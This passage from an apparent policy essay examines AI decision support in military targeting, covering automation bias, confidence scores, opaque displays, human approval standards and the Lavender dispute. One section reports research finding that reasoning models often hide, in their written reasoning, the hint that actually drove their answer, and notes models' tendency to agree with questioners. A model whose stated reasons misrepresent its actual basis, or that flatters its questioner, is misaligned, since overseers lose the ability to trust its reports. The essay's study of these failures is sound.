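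The quality of the advice explains much of the difference between these results and those of the aircraft experiments, in which some participants followed wrong advice. Advice on the aircraft was right only about half the time, so participants who could identify aircraft reasonably well lost nothing by ignoring it. The fact-checking AI gave useful advice, and people who ignored it made more mistakes.

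Agarwal and colleagues found that the most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. When people had to make every decision, the estimate clearly helped them, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact percentage.

This is a poor model for approving strikes. The researchers counted every wrong answer equally, whereas bombing a clinic is much worse than leaving a barracks standing for another day. Even with calibrated software, staff who automatically approved 100 buildings that each had a 95% chance of being military would hit about five civilian ones. Targeting software may also be badly calibrated, for example if it has counted three copies of one old entry as separate sources.

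### Training and clearer displays

The West Point results are encouraging about training, but they don't show that it works. A better test would teach a randomly chosen half of a class about the software's errors this term and the other half next term, and give everyone the same task in between. The test should use the system that students will work with later and include cases where it misses a problem without warning.

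The content of the training matters. Patriot crews drilled plenty, but the drills may have taught them to act quickly without asking questions. A short general course on AI might also lead people to rely on it too much. In the nine-country survey, people with some background in AI relied on its advice more than people with almost none, although Horowitz and Kahn did not test whether learning about AI caused the difference.

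Staff would probably gain more from specific instruction on what their program checks and what they must check themselves, including whether the program checks the age of intelligence. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues recommends standards for what users must understand about a system, partly because some drivers have overestimated what Tesla's Autopilot software can do.

Tesla's experience also suggests warnings may not be enough. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts with a software update. By April 2024 US regulators had opened an investigation into the update. The investigation doesn't prove the new alerts failed, but an army should test its own alerts before relying on them.

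A display can also make important information easier to see. After the Vincennes disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screen, so that the crew would not have to work out the direction from changing numbers during a battle. A target file could similarly show "last observed March 2019" beside the word "barracks". This seems more promising than another warning, because the officer would see the date without opening another window.

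### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

Another remedy is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the software's. An analyst would look at the photograph, write "clinic, probably", and only then look at the software's label.

The aircraft experiments can't show how much it helps to answer before seeing the advice, because all the participants did so. A proper test would show the advice first to a randomly chosen half. The experiments do show that answering first is an incomplete remedy, since some cadets and civilians recorded the right answer and then abandoned it.

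Agarwal and colleagues did not design a system that combines people's judgements with the AI's, partly because people might exaggerate their views to influence the result. They estimate that such a system would add almost nothing to accuracy if the AI could decide alone whenever it was confident. An army that requires human approval of every target can't draw the same conclusion. Their results also suggest a danger in collecting judgements, because people who already overrate their own evidence may defend a judgement more stubbornly once they have written it down.

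A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti offers some support for the approach. Kahn and colleagues summarise it as finding that designs that make users think critically and verify outputs independently work best against automation bias, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

The stronger argument for using the practice on target records is that it produces independent evidence, and a mismatch with the label gives the commander a recorded reason to ask for another image. At three minutes each, 1,000 buildings would take 50 hours, or five hours for a team of ten. That seems manageable for fixed sites chosen before a war. The practice would not help a commander who sees only a short written summary, because they have no separate evidence to judge.

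### Planting known errors

Planting known errors can show whether reviewers miss the same mistakes. If supervisors did it regularly, it might also keep analysts alert, though neither the aircraft experiments nor the fact-checking study tested this. The closest evidence is Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make fewer automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy varies.

Suppose a program mislabels one building in 500, and an analyst reviews 50 buildings a day. She will encounter an error about once every ten working days. If her supervisor plants one additional error a day, she will encounter about eleven in the same period and have more reason to keep looking.

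The results would also give a rough measure of her accuracy. If she missed 10 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of her miss rate would be 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The estimate would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were equally hard to find. If the planted errors involved schools with bright playgrounds, for example, the test would be too easy, because she must also spot clinics behind unmarked doors.

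The main danger is that a record planted to test analysts could reach a real strike list. Supervisors could avoid this by planting records only in a separate practice copy, but analysts who recognised the copy might check carefully only there. If supervisors mixed planted records into real work, they would need a reliable way to remove every one before approval. They would also have to investigate every reported error as though it might be real, since an analyst who thinks she has found a test may not pursue it.

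## Outputs the approver cannot check

An alert and sceptical officer can still approve a wrong target if her screen omits the information she needs to find the mistake. This problem is called opacity, which means that the approver cannot see how software produced an output or what data it used. Opacity has at least four causes, although people often describe it as a single property of "black box" AI. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about the others.

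A model may be too complex to follow. An image classifier, for example, uses millions of learned numbers to turn the pixels of a photograph into a label. An engineer can print out all these numbers and still be unable to explain why the classifier labelled a particular roof "barracks".

The screen may also leave out sources and dates. A program that displays "military, 98%" may store the date of the observation in a field that its designers chose not to show. This can happen with a spreadsheet as easily as with a neural network.

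Intelligence agencies sometimes withhold details to protect their informants and sensors, and companies do so to protect their designs. Project Maven has a classified budget and has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that secrecy forces them to rely on educated guesswork about some of the systems. An approver may have access to material that reporters and academics don't, but she can face the same obstacle when another agency sends her an informant's conclusion without the report behind it.

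A user may also lack the training to understand what is on the screen. In Airwars's fictional strike, for example, the analyst can't check the automatic translation because he doesn't speak the dialect. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, runs an AI certification course that it says it adapts to the different problems of developers and users. Such a course can teach an officer what a confidence score means, but it can't supply the date of an observation if the program doesn't display it.

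### A readable rule and an unreadable model

Suppose an analyst correctly recorded a building as a barracks in 2016, and it has since become a clinic. Two programs assess the building, and an officer is reviewing it in 2026.

The first program recommends any site whose record says "barracks", "headquarters" or "depot", unless the no-strike list has an entry within 100 metres. The rule is simple enough for the officer to work through by hand, and she finds that the program applied it correctly. The recommendation is still wrong. It depends on the word "barracks" in the record, and the program doesn't show when anyone last had evidence that the site was one.

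The second program is a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and nobody can explain why it ranked the building 14th out of 600. But it lists the source and date of every input beside the rank. The officer sees that the roof was in a satellite photograph this week, while the only evidence of soldiers inside is the entry from 2016. She cannot follow the ranking, but she knows to ask for recent evidence of who uses the building.

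The approver is therefore more likely to catch the out-of-date record with the unreadable model, though the readable rule would be better for catching some other mistakes.

| Mistake | Readable rule without dates | Unreadable model with sources and dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The building's use has changed | No sign of it on the screen | An old date gives a reason to check |
| Two sources copied a third | No sign of it on the screen | Visible, if the list gives the origin of each source |
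| The program counts any building near a base as part of the base | Visible in the rule | Hidden |
| The program mistakes a shadow for a vehicle | Cannot happen, because the rule uses no images | Hidden, unless the officer opens the image |

A list of dated inputs can also mislead. If this week's photograph is at the top, the officer may assume the whole assessment is that recent, even though the photograph shows only that the building is still standing. The display needs to show a date beside each claim, so that "soldiers use this building" is marked 2016 even when other inputs are newer.

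Engineers can also test which inputs mattered by removing them one at a time and running the model again. If the building stays near 14th without the new photograph but falls to 400th without the 2016 entry, its rank depends mostly on the old entry. The test can miss the influence of two inputs that carry the same information, because removing only one may change little even if the pair decided the result.

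### What a confidence score measures

A classifier usually gives each category a raw score and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. In the common method, called softmax, the confidence for category *k* is

p(k) = e^(z(k)) / Σ e^(z(j))

where z(k) is the raw score for that category and the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose a classifier knows three kinds of building and gives a photograph raw scores of 5 for barracks, 1.5 for warehouse and 1 for factory. The confidence for "barracks" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 4.5 + 2.7), or about 0.95.

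The classifier has no category for clinics, so it cannot assign any probability to one. A former barracks with a clinic inside looks much like a barracks from above, and the classifier gives the label "barracks" a score of 0.95. The score measures how much better the image fits "barracks" than the other available labels, and it does not show whether the soldiers have left.

Even as a judgement about the image, a score of 0.95 is useful only if the classifier is calibrated. To check, engineers collect the images that scored about 0.95 and count how many were labelled correctly. If 95 in 100 were, the score is accurate, at least for images of that kind. An experimental US Air Force targeting program was badly calibrated in 2021. Military Times reports that it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, with a stated confidence of 90%. An officer who believed that figure would have expected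 10 wrong answers in every 100 and got about 75. The general who described the program blamed the training data.

A program's confidence scores can also lose their calibration when the setting changes. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the algorithms American staff first used to support Ukraine in 2022 did not suit snow or tanks, and that the staff had companies retrain them overnight on new images. A score that engineers had checked against desert photographs would have been little help to a user deciding how far to trust the program outside Kyiv.

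Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated, so its score of 0.95 is the chance that the building was built as a barracks. Suppose also that 9.5% of barracks change use within ten years without looking any different, as the decay model gives at 1% a year. The chance that this building is still a barracks after ten years is 0.95 × 0.905, or about 86%. Roughly one such building in seven would be something else, but an officer who read the score as the chance of a military target would expect one in twenty.

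A correct detection can have the same gap. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives the account of the survivor, a labourer named Barakat, who lost an arm. He said that he and two friends, who both died, were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but a higher confidence score would not have helped anyone learn who was in it.

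Some scores are not probabilities. The software in the Airwars story rates residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to the enemy force, and classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. The man under review scores seven. An analyst might read this as a 70% chance, but the true figure could be 7% or 97%, and the army can't know which unless it has checked how many people with that score turned out to be members. The cut-off then removes what little information the score had, because the next person in the chain sees only "member".

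### Where the 60% figure for Maven comes from

The 60% figure for Maven's accuracy comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) carries an extract dated 29 February that year, so the tests are now nearly three years old or older. Another second-hand account, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, says the human analysts who scored 84% in the comparison worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training images came disproportionately from deserts and that Maven did worse elsewhere.

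Earlier figures don't form a trend with this one. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that the first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into its combat trials. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

Both could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stretch of drone video contains 100 vehicles, and the program puts boxes around 80 of them and around 100 rocks and sheds. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56%, are wrong. A supplier would naturally quote the 80%, while a tired analyst would quote the 56%. It is unclear from the reports of the 60% figure whether it counts missed objects or wrongly labelled ones. The difference matters because a missed tank and a shed labelled as a tank endanger different people.

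No newer figure appears to have been published. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* quotes someone from the programme who measures a good year by how quickly the models run and says the delay fell by 80% in one year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that NGA has also begun to accredit models for accuracy and reliability. Published results from that scheme, broken down by terrain and type of object, would be much more useful than the old percentage.

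Shabibi argues that there is no evidence Maven has made targeting more accurate. The available figures do not show an improvement, but they do not rule one out either. A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction would not settle whether accuracy had improved, since deaths also depend on the number and location of strikes. Even perfect object recognition would not have exposed the outdated record at Minab, because the school was in a building that had once belonged to the base.

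### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

If opacity lets errors through, explanations ought to help people catch them. Experiments give this only limited support.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou et al., 2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. The AI's help improved people's results, but explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

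In targeting, such an effect could be harmful even if it raised average accuracy. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Without explanations, an officer accepts 6 of the wrong ones and rejects 10 of the right ones, making 16 mistakes. With explanations, she trusts the software more, so she accepts 7 of the wrong ones and rejects only 5 of the right ones. Her total falls to 12 mistakes, but she approves one more wrong target.

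Vasconcelos, Jörke, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people who could see the AI's proposed route followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only its answer. On easier mazes, the route made little difference. Seeing the route probably helped on hard mazes because tracing it takes much less time and effort than solving the maze from scratch, and anyone can see if it runs through a wall.

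An explanation of a target label seldom contains everything needed to check it, as a route drawn through a maze does. If software highlights the long roof and parade ground that led it to label a site "barracks", the officer can confirm that both are there and become more confident in a label that is out of date. A note such as "Soldiers seen in March 2019, open image" would help her check whether the label is current, because she can open the image, read the date and notice that nothing supports the label after that month.

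Reviews of the wider research have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no clear difference. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review is consistent with this, and also warned that some explanations increase misplaced trust. Most of this research used volunteers with little at stake, and it covers too many kinds of explanation to justify rejecting them all. But it suggests that an army should test whether a particular kind of explanation helps people catch wrong recommendations before counting it as a safeguard.

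### What language models add

Manson says that language models speed up the steps around finding targets in images, but don't find the targets themselves. According to GZERO Media (2026), she puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards, and warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 5,000 targets come to one every 17 seconds. Few people could open the source documents at that rate, so most approvers would have to rely on the summary as evidence.

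Wood and colleagues note that suppliers advertise language models for drafting briefings and producing "narrative explanations". Palantir claims that users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask questions in plain English and request clarification of an output. An officer could type "Why is this building on the list?" and receive a clear, well-written answer. That answer may omit caveats from the original documents, and the reasons it gives may have little to do with the recommendation.

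Models appear to drop caveats more often than human staff do. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Several of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, stated conclusions more broadly than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in model summaries as in human ones. One of the changes they counted was a shift from the past tense to the present, such as from "patients in the trial improved" to "patients improve". The same kind of change in a target summary would turn "soldiers were seen in March 2019" into "soldiers use the building", removing the date that might have saved the clinic.

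The study covered scientific papers, and the models are now old, so its percentages can't be applied to Maven. Daitzman raises the same worry about war in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*. He argues that a model can turn stale data into a plausible summary, but gives no example of this happening. Keeping the caveat may not be enough either. In a scene imagined in MIT Technology Review's *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (2023), a chatbot tells a commander that none of the nearby buildings is civilian and adds that nobody has yet confirmed this manually. The commander can see the caveat but has little time to check, because the truck he is watching is about to disappear down an alley.

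Stated reasons are harder to check than summaries because there is no original document to compare them with. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested stated reasons indirectly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a note that an expert favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning supported the answer on other grounds.

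An old label in a target folder could work like one of those hints. A model might call a building a barracks because the 2016 record calls it one, then justify the answer by citing the perimeter wall and the parade ground. The officer would find both in the photograph and conclude that the image independently supported the label. Swapping the label, as in the earlier test of image software, would show whether this happens. If the answers change with the label but the written reasons never mention it, staff should not treat those reasons as an account of how the model reached its answer. Newer models may do better than the two in the study, but they would need to be tested the same way to confirm it.

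Research on ordinary users suggests that good prose makes the problem worse. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

As one possible guardrail, Manson mentions having a model check its own answer before showing it. This could catch a missing "probable" if the model compares its summary with the source line by line, but it could not reveal that the clinic had moved in, because the check uses the same folder as the original answer. She also notes that models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them, so an officer who asks "This is a barracks, isn't it?" weakens the check.

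Engineers can avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software, instead of the model, to supply the most important facts. The software can copy the observation date, the source and the analyst's original wording from the database and print them beside the model's summary. The summary may still overstate the certainty, but the officer can compare it with the analyst's "Probable barracks" on the same page.

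### Tested reliability or reasons

Some people think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Soldiers rely on satellite navigation without knowing how to calculate a position from the signals. On this view, a program that correctly identified 990 of 1,000 test buildings deserves more trust than one that identified 900 and gave excellent reasons. The experiments on explanations support this view, because people often found the reasons persuasive when the answer was wrong.

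The opposing view is that approving an attack means judging that there are good grounds for attacking that specific place. A success rate describes a whole group of cases, so an officer who knows only that the program is right 99 times in 100 cannot tell whether the building in front of her is an exception. If it is, the only justification she can give the victims' families is the program's average. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* raises a related concern, that AI now produces conclusions faster than anyone can question them or understand the reasoning behind them.

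The comparison with medicine is weakest on feedback. Researchers in a drug trial follow the patients and count who recovers, but after a strike the army may never learn who was in the building, so it can't be sure how often its targeting was right. Tests before a war help, but they cover only the conditions their designers thought of, and in war the terrain, the camouflage and the enemy's habits all change. A good test score is strong evidence that a classifier recognises barracks like those in the test, but it doesn't show whether a ten-year-old record is still true.

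Still, an approver mostly needs evidence about the target rather than an explanation of the model's inner workings. To decide about the former barracks, she needs to know what shows that soldiers use it today, who observed this and when. A complete account of the network's arithmetic would not answer any of those questions. She should therefore use test results to decide how far to trust the step from photograph to "looks like a barracks", and base any approval of an attack on dated evidence about the individual building. If an army had to choose, it should add a date to every claim in its target files before funding research into readable neural networks.

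A target file built this way would separate the claims that a single score runs together:

| Claim | Evidence | Last observed | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The building looks like a barracks | Classifier, satellite image | This week | 0.95, tested on similar terrain |
| Soldiers use it | One analyst's entry | 2016 | "Probable" |
| No protected site is there | No entry on the no-strike list | Date of last local survey unknown | None given |

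The officer can see in a few seconds that the high score belongs to the least important claim. The table also makes it harder to mistake a search of the no-strike list that found nothing for an observation that no clinic is there.

Secrecy limits how much a file can show. Naming an informant to everyone who handles a target could get the informant killed. But an agency can usually leave out the name and still give the type of source, the date, and whether the informant saw the soldiers or heard about them from someone else. Company secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information, because the date of a photograph reveals nothing about how a classifier works. If the date is too sensitive to show, the approver should know that it is missing, and someone who can see it should have to confirm that the information is recent enough.

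Showing the date of every input would also clutter the file. A building with 60 inputs would have 60 dates, and an officer with two minutes would probably not read them. The file could instead show the date of the newest direct evidence for each claim the attack depends on, with the oldest of those dates at the top. For the clinic, the top date would be 2016.

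## When human approval is a real check

A file that dates every claim helps only if the approver has time to read it and is free to say no. Otherwise her approval is nominal, meaning she has formally consented to the attack without the means to find an error in the case for it. Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising that a human decides, but that promise is worth much less if the approval is nominal.

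### Standards of human control

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main US standard. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the task. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to supervise an automatic gun, while an officer choosing a building to bomb tomorrow has hours.

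The directive gives no test of what is appropriate, so a headquarters could claim to comply whether it spent two minutes or two hours on each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new text left the phrase unexplained.

It is also doubtful that the directive covers decision-support systems. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out potential targets to an operator or prioritize selected targets, much as targeting software does. Whether the directive covers Maven therefore depends on whether Maven is part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary.

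Even if the directive covers Maven, it is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. If a missile hits the building the commander chose, but the building has since become a clinic, the weapon has worked as intended and the mistake is in the target file. One design rule that would help calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can see and audit. It would be a good reason to show the date of each observation in target files.

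The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more broadly, to military AI in general. They call for personnel to understand the technology and its data sources and to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but they don't define "appropriate" either.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but supporters generally want a person to understand the situation, have time to think and be able to stop the attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes the directive's wording as far short of that aim. The campaign has mostly concerned weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its reasoning applies equally to an officer approving a target list,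 but a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not protect people from that officer's mistakes.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, objects to treating human control as a general safeguard. She points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer is more reliable and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The pilots are still responsible. Kahn is right that more human control is not always safer, but the comparison has limits. The flight computer works from current sensor readings, and everyone on deck knows within seconds whether the launch succeeded. An officer working from a ten-year-old record has neither current data nor such quick feedback.

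In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account of meaningful human control, with two requirements. The first, "tracking", requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The second, "tracing", requires its actions to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. A "system" can include people and procedures as well as software, so the account covers decision support.

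Commanders have a strong reason not to bomb clinics. If a barracks becomes a clinic, a targeting process that tracks this reason will drop the building from the list. A process that relies on the 2019 entry will keep it there, and adding an officer who approves every listed target won't change that. An army could test its process by taking 50 former military sites that it knows civilians now use, running their old records through a rehearsal, and counting how many the process rejects. The second requirement isn't met if the only person who understands the software works for the supplier and doesn't know how the headquarters uses it.

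This account doesn't require a person to approve each target. In principle, an automatic system could meet both requirements where a process with five human signatures fails them. Some people will see that as a flaw, because they think a person should decide whether to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. But it helps in catching errors, because the focus is on whether the outcome depends on the facts.

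A fifth standard, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, explicitly covers approvers. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. In a passage quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train personnel who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and approvers need more than training.

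| Standard | What it asks for | Does it cover decision support? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow "appropriate" human judgement | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | "Appropriate" judgement and an understanding of the technology | Yes |
| Meaningful human control, in campaigners' use | An informed person with time to think and power to stop the attack | The reasoning does, but most proposals concern autonomous weapons |
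| Tracking and tracing | Outcomes that respond to human reasons and facts, and a person who understands the system | Yes |
| Political Declaration | Trained users and approvers | Yes |

### Five conditions for catching an error

These standards don't specify what a headquarters should give the approving officer. To stop a wrong strike, she needs evidence from a source other than the recommendation or the record behind it, because checking the record against itself won't reveal its errors. The evidence must also be relevant. For a building, it must usually concern who uses the building now. She also needs time to examine the evidence, the competence to understand it, and the authority to refuse the target.

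Suppose a colonel is asked to approve an attack on the former barracks that is now a clinic, and she has all but one of these.

| What she lacks | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Independent evidence | She spends an hour on four detailed reports, all of which took the word "barracks" from the 2019 entry. They agree, and she approves. |
| Relevant information | She has a satellite image from this morning, but it shows only the roof. She sees nothing wrong and approves. |
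| Time | The file includes video of patients at the door. She has 20 seconds for each target and never opens it. |
| Competence | She watches the video but mistakes the morning queue for soldiers reporting for duty. |
| Authority | She recognises the clinic and says so, but her job is only to confirm that the file is complete. The strike goes ahead. |

The colonel without independent evidence is the hardest case to spot, because she looks diligent. If she can see from the four reports that they all go back to 2019, she can refuse the target because there is nothing newer. But she still can't tell the clinic from real barracks whose files are equally old, so she would have to hold up many valid targets to stop each wrong one.

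Formal authority to refuse a strike can also have little effect in practice. If a colonel can approve a strike with one click but must explain a refusal in writing to a general who has promised a thousand strikes by morning, the colonel will probably refuse less often than the evidence warrants.

The same person has to meet all the conditions. Before the Belgrade bombing, the officer who doubted the target had the information and the headquarters in Naples had the authority, but his doubts did not reach Naples clearly enough to stop the strike.

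Most real approvers meet each condition some of the time. A rough model of the chance that an approver stops a wrong target is

P(stop) = e × r × t × c × a

where *e* is the share of wrong targets for which she has independent evidence, *r* is the share of those cases in which the evidence is relevant, and *t*, *c* and *a* are the shares of the remaining cases in which she has time to examine it, understands it and can refuse. If each is 80%, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She would stop only one wrong target in three, even though each part of the arrangement sounds fairly good. Perfect training would raise the figure to 41%. If any one of the five is zero, so is the product.

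Even with all five, she may make a mistake, like the people in the aircraft experiments who abandoned right answers when they got wrong advice.

A headquarters can look for nominal approval in its own logs. Suppose that 2% of the targets an officer sees are wrong and that she catches half of these. Out of 500 targets, she should refuse about five, and the chance that she refuses none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If she has approved all 500, either far fewer than 2% of the targets were wrong or she caught far fewer than half of the wrong ones. A high refusal rate would be harder to interpret, because she might be refusing good targets.

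### Reviewing a thousand targets in a day

Time is the easiest of the five conditions to calculate. General Kurilla put Central Command's figure at over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to open the newest image, compare it with the record, search for protected sites nearby and write down a reason for the decision. Reviewing a thousand targets would then take 500 hours of work a day, which would require about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift.

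| Review of each target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 30 minutes by each of two people | 1,000 | 125 |

According to Probasco, about 20 Maven users matched a cell of more than 2,000 people. By comparison, 20 users working an eight-hour shift would have 160 hours between them, or 9.6 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they did nothing but verify them. If they spent a quarter of the shift on verification and the rest on finding targets and planning strikes, they would have 2.4 minutes per target. Sixty people working in three shifts of 20 could spend nearly 29 minutes on each target over 24 hours, again if they only verified targets.

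A smaller staff doesn't necessarily do less checking. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2,000 people as support staff, so many of them may never have checked a target, and software may have replaced their routine work without reducing safety. An army could test this by giving a small cell with Maven and a large cell without it the same list, with the same planted errors, and counting how many errors each finds.

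Careful review was probably feasible over the war with Iran as a whole. The 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days averaged about 342 a day, which 22 people could review at 30 minutes each. Review was much harder on the first day, but an army can review fixed targets before a war starts. Three people could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 buildings in a month of ordinary working days. At the illustrative rate of 1% a year, fewer than one of those records would go out of date over the next month. Targets that appear during the fighting can't be reviewed in advance, so they need more reviewers or a slower pace.

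### Where the saved time goes

The best argument that software helps human control is that it takes over tedious work. Analysts who no longer copy detections from one system to another can use the time to check what a building is. Kahn expects that "in a perfect world" AI would let military users give more attention to higher-level choices, such as compliance with the law of war. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 also envisages that AI would corroborate data by comparing several sources, which could help reviewers as well as save time.

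Suppose an analyst spends 40 minutes gathering data on each target and 20 minutes verifying it, and so finishes eight targets in an eight-hour day. If software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes, how the analyst uses the 30 minutes saved on each target depends on how many targets headquarters asks for.

| Targets per analyst per day | Minutes gathering data on each | Minutes verifying each |
| --- | --- | --- |
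| 8, before the software | 40 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 50 |
| 16 | 10 | 20 |
| 24 | 10 | 10 |

With the same eight targets, the analyst can spend more than twice as long verifying each one. With 16, each target gets as much checking as before, but the analyst will mistakenly approve twice as many if the error rate stays the same. With 24, each target gets half as much checking as it did before the software. A headquarters could protect verification time by limiting the number of targets per analyst. Officials have instead praised Maven for the number of targets it lets them strike, which suggests that at least some of the saved time has gone into producing more targets.

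### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known alleged case of nominal approval. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, reviewers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from checking a sample of several hundred names that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

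If those claims are right, one reviewer could approve 1,000 people as targets in under six hours, and about 100 of them would be wrongly marked. Checking that each target was male would catch any women wrongly marked, but it would miss all the men who were.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Calling Lavender a database doesn't settle the matter, because officers can use a database to produce a list of names. The statement about independent examination directly contradicts the account, but a rule requiring examinations doesn't show how long they took.

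Kahn and colleagues also doubt the first account. Citing a later report, published in 2024 by the Washington Post journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they judge that the claim about reviews lasting only seconds was "likely incorrect". In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and describe the controversy as beyond the scope of their paper, so their judgement is a reason for caution about the 20-second figure but does not refute it.

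Their explanation moves much of the responsibility from the reviewer to the commander who set the threshold. If he accepts names with a 90% chance of being right, and the scores are calibrated, about 10 in every 100 will be wrong. Even with 20 minutes, a reviewer will remove those names only if she has evidence that the software did not use. The dispute over how many seconds reviewers spent therefore matters less, unless the longer reviews also brought in new evidence. Time-stamped logs showing what reviewers opened and how often they rejected a name would be better evidence than unnamed officers' accounts or an official denial.

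### The official position and the testimony against it

The Pentagon says that people choose the targets, give the orders and answer for them. Lyngaas reports that a Pentagon official told CNN a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The official said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Another official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that it gives commanders the most current picture available.

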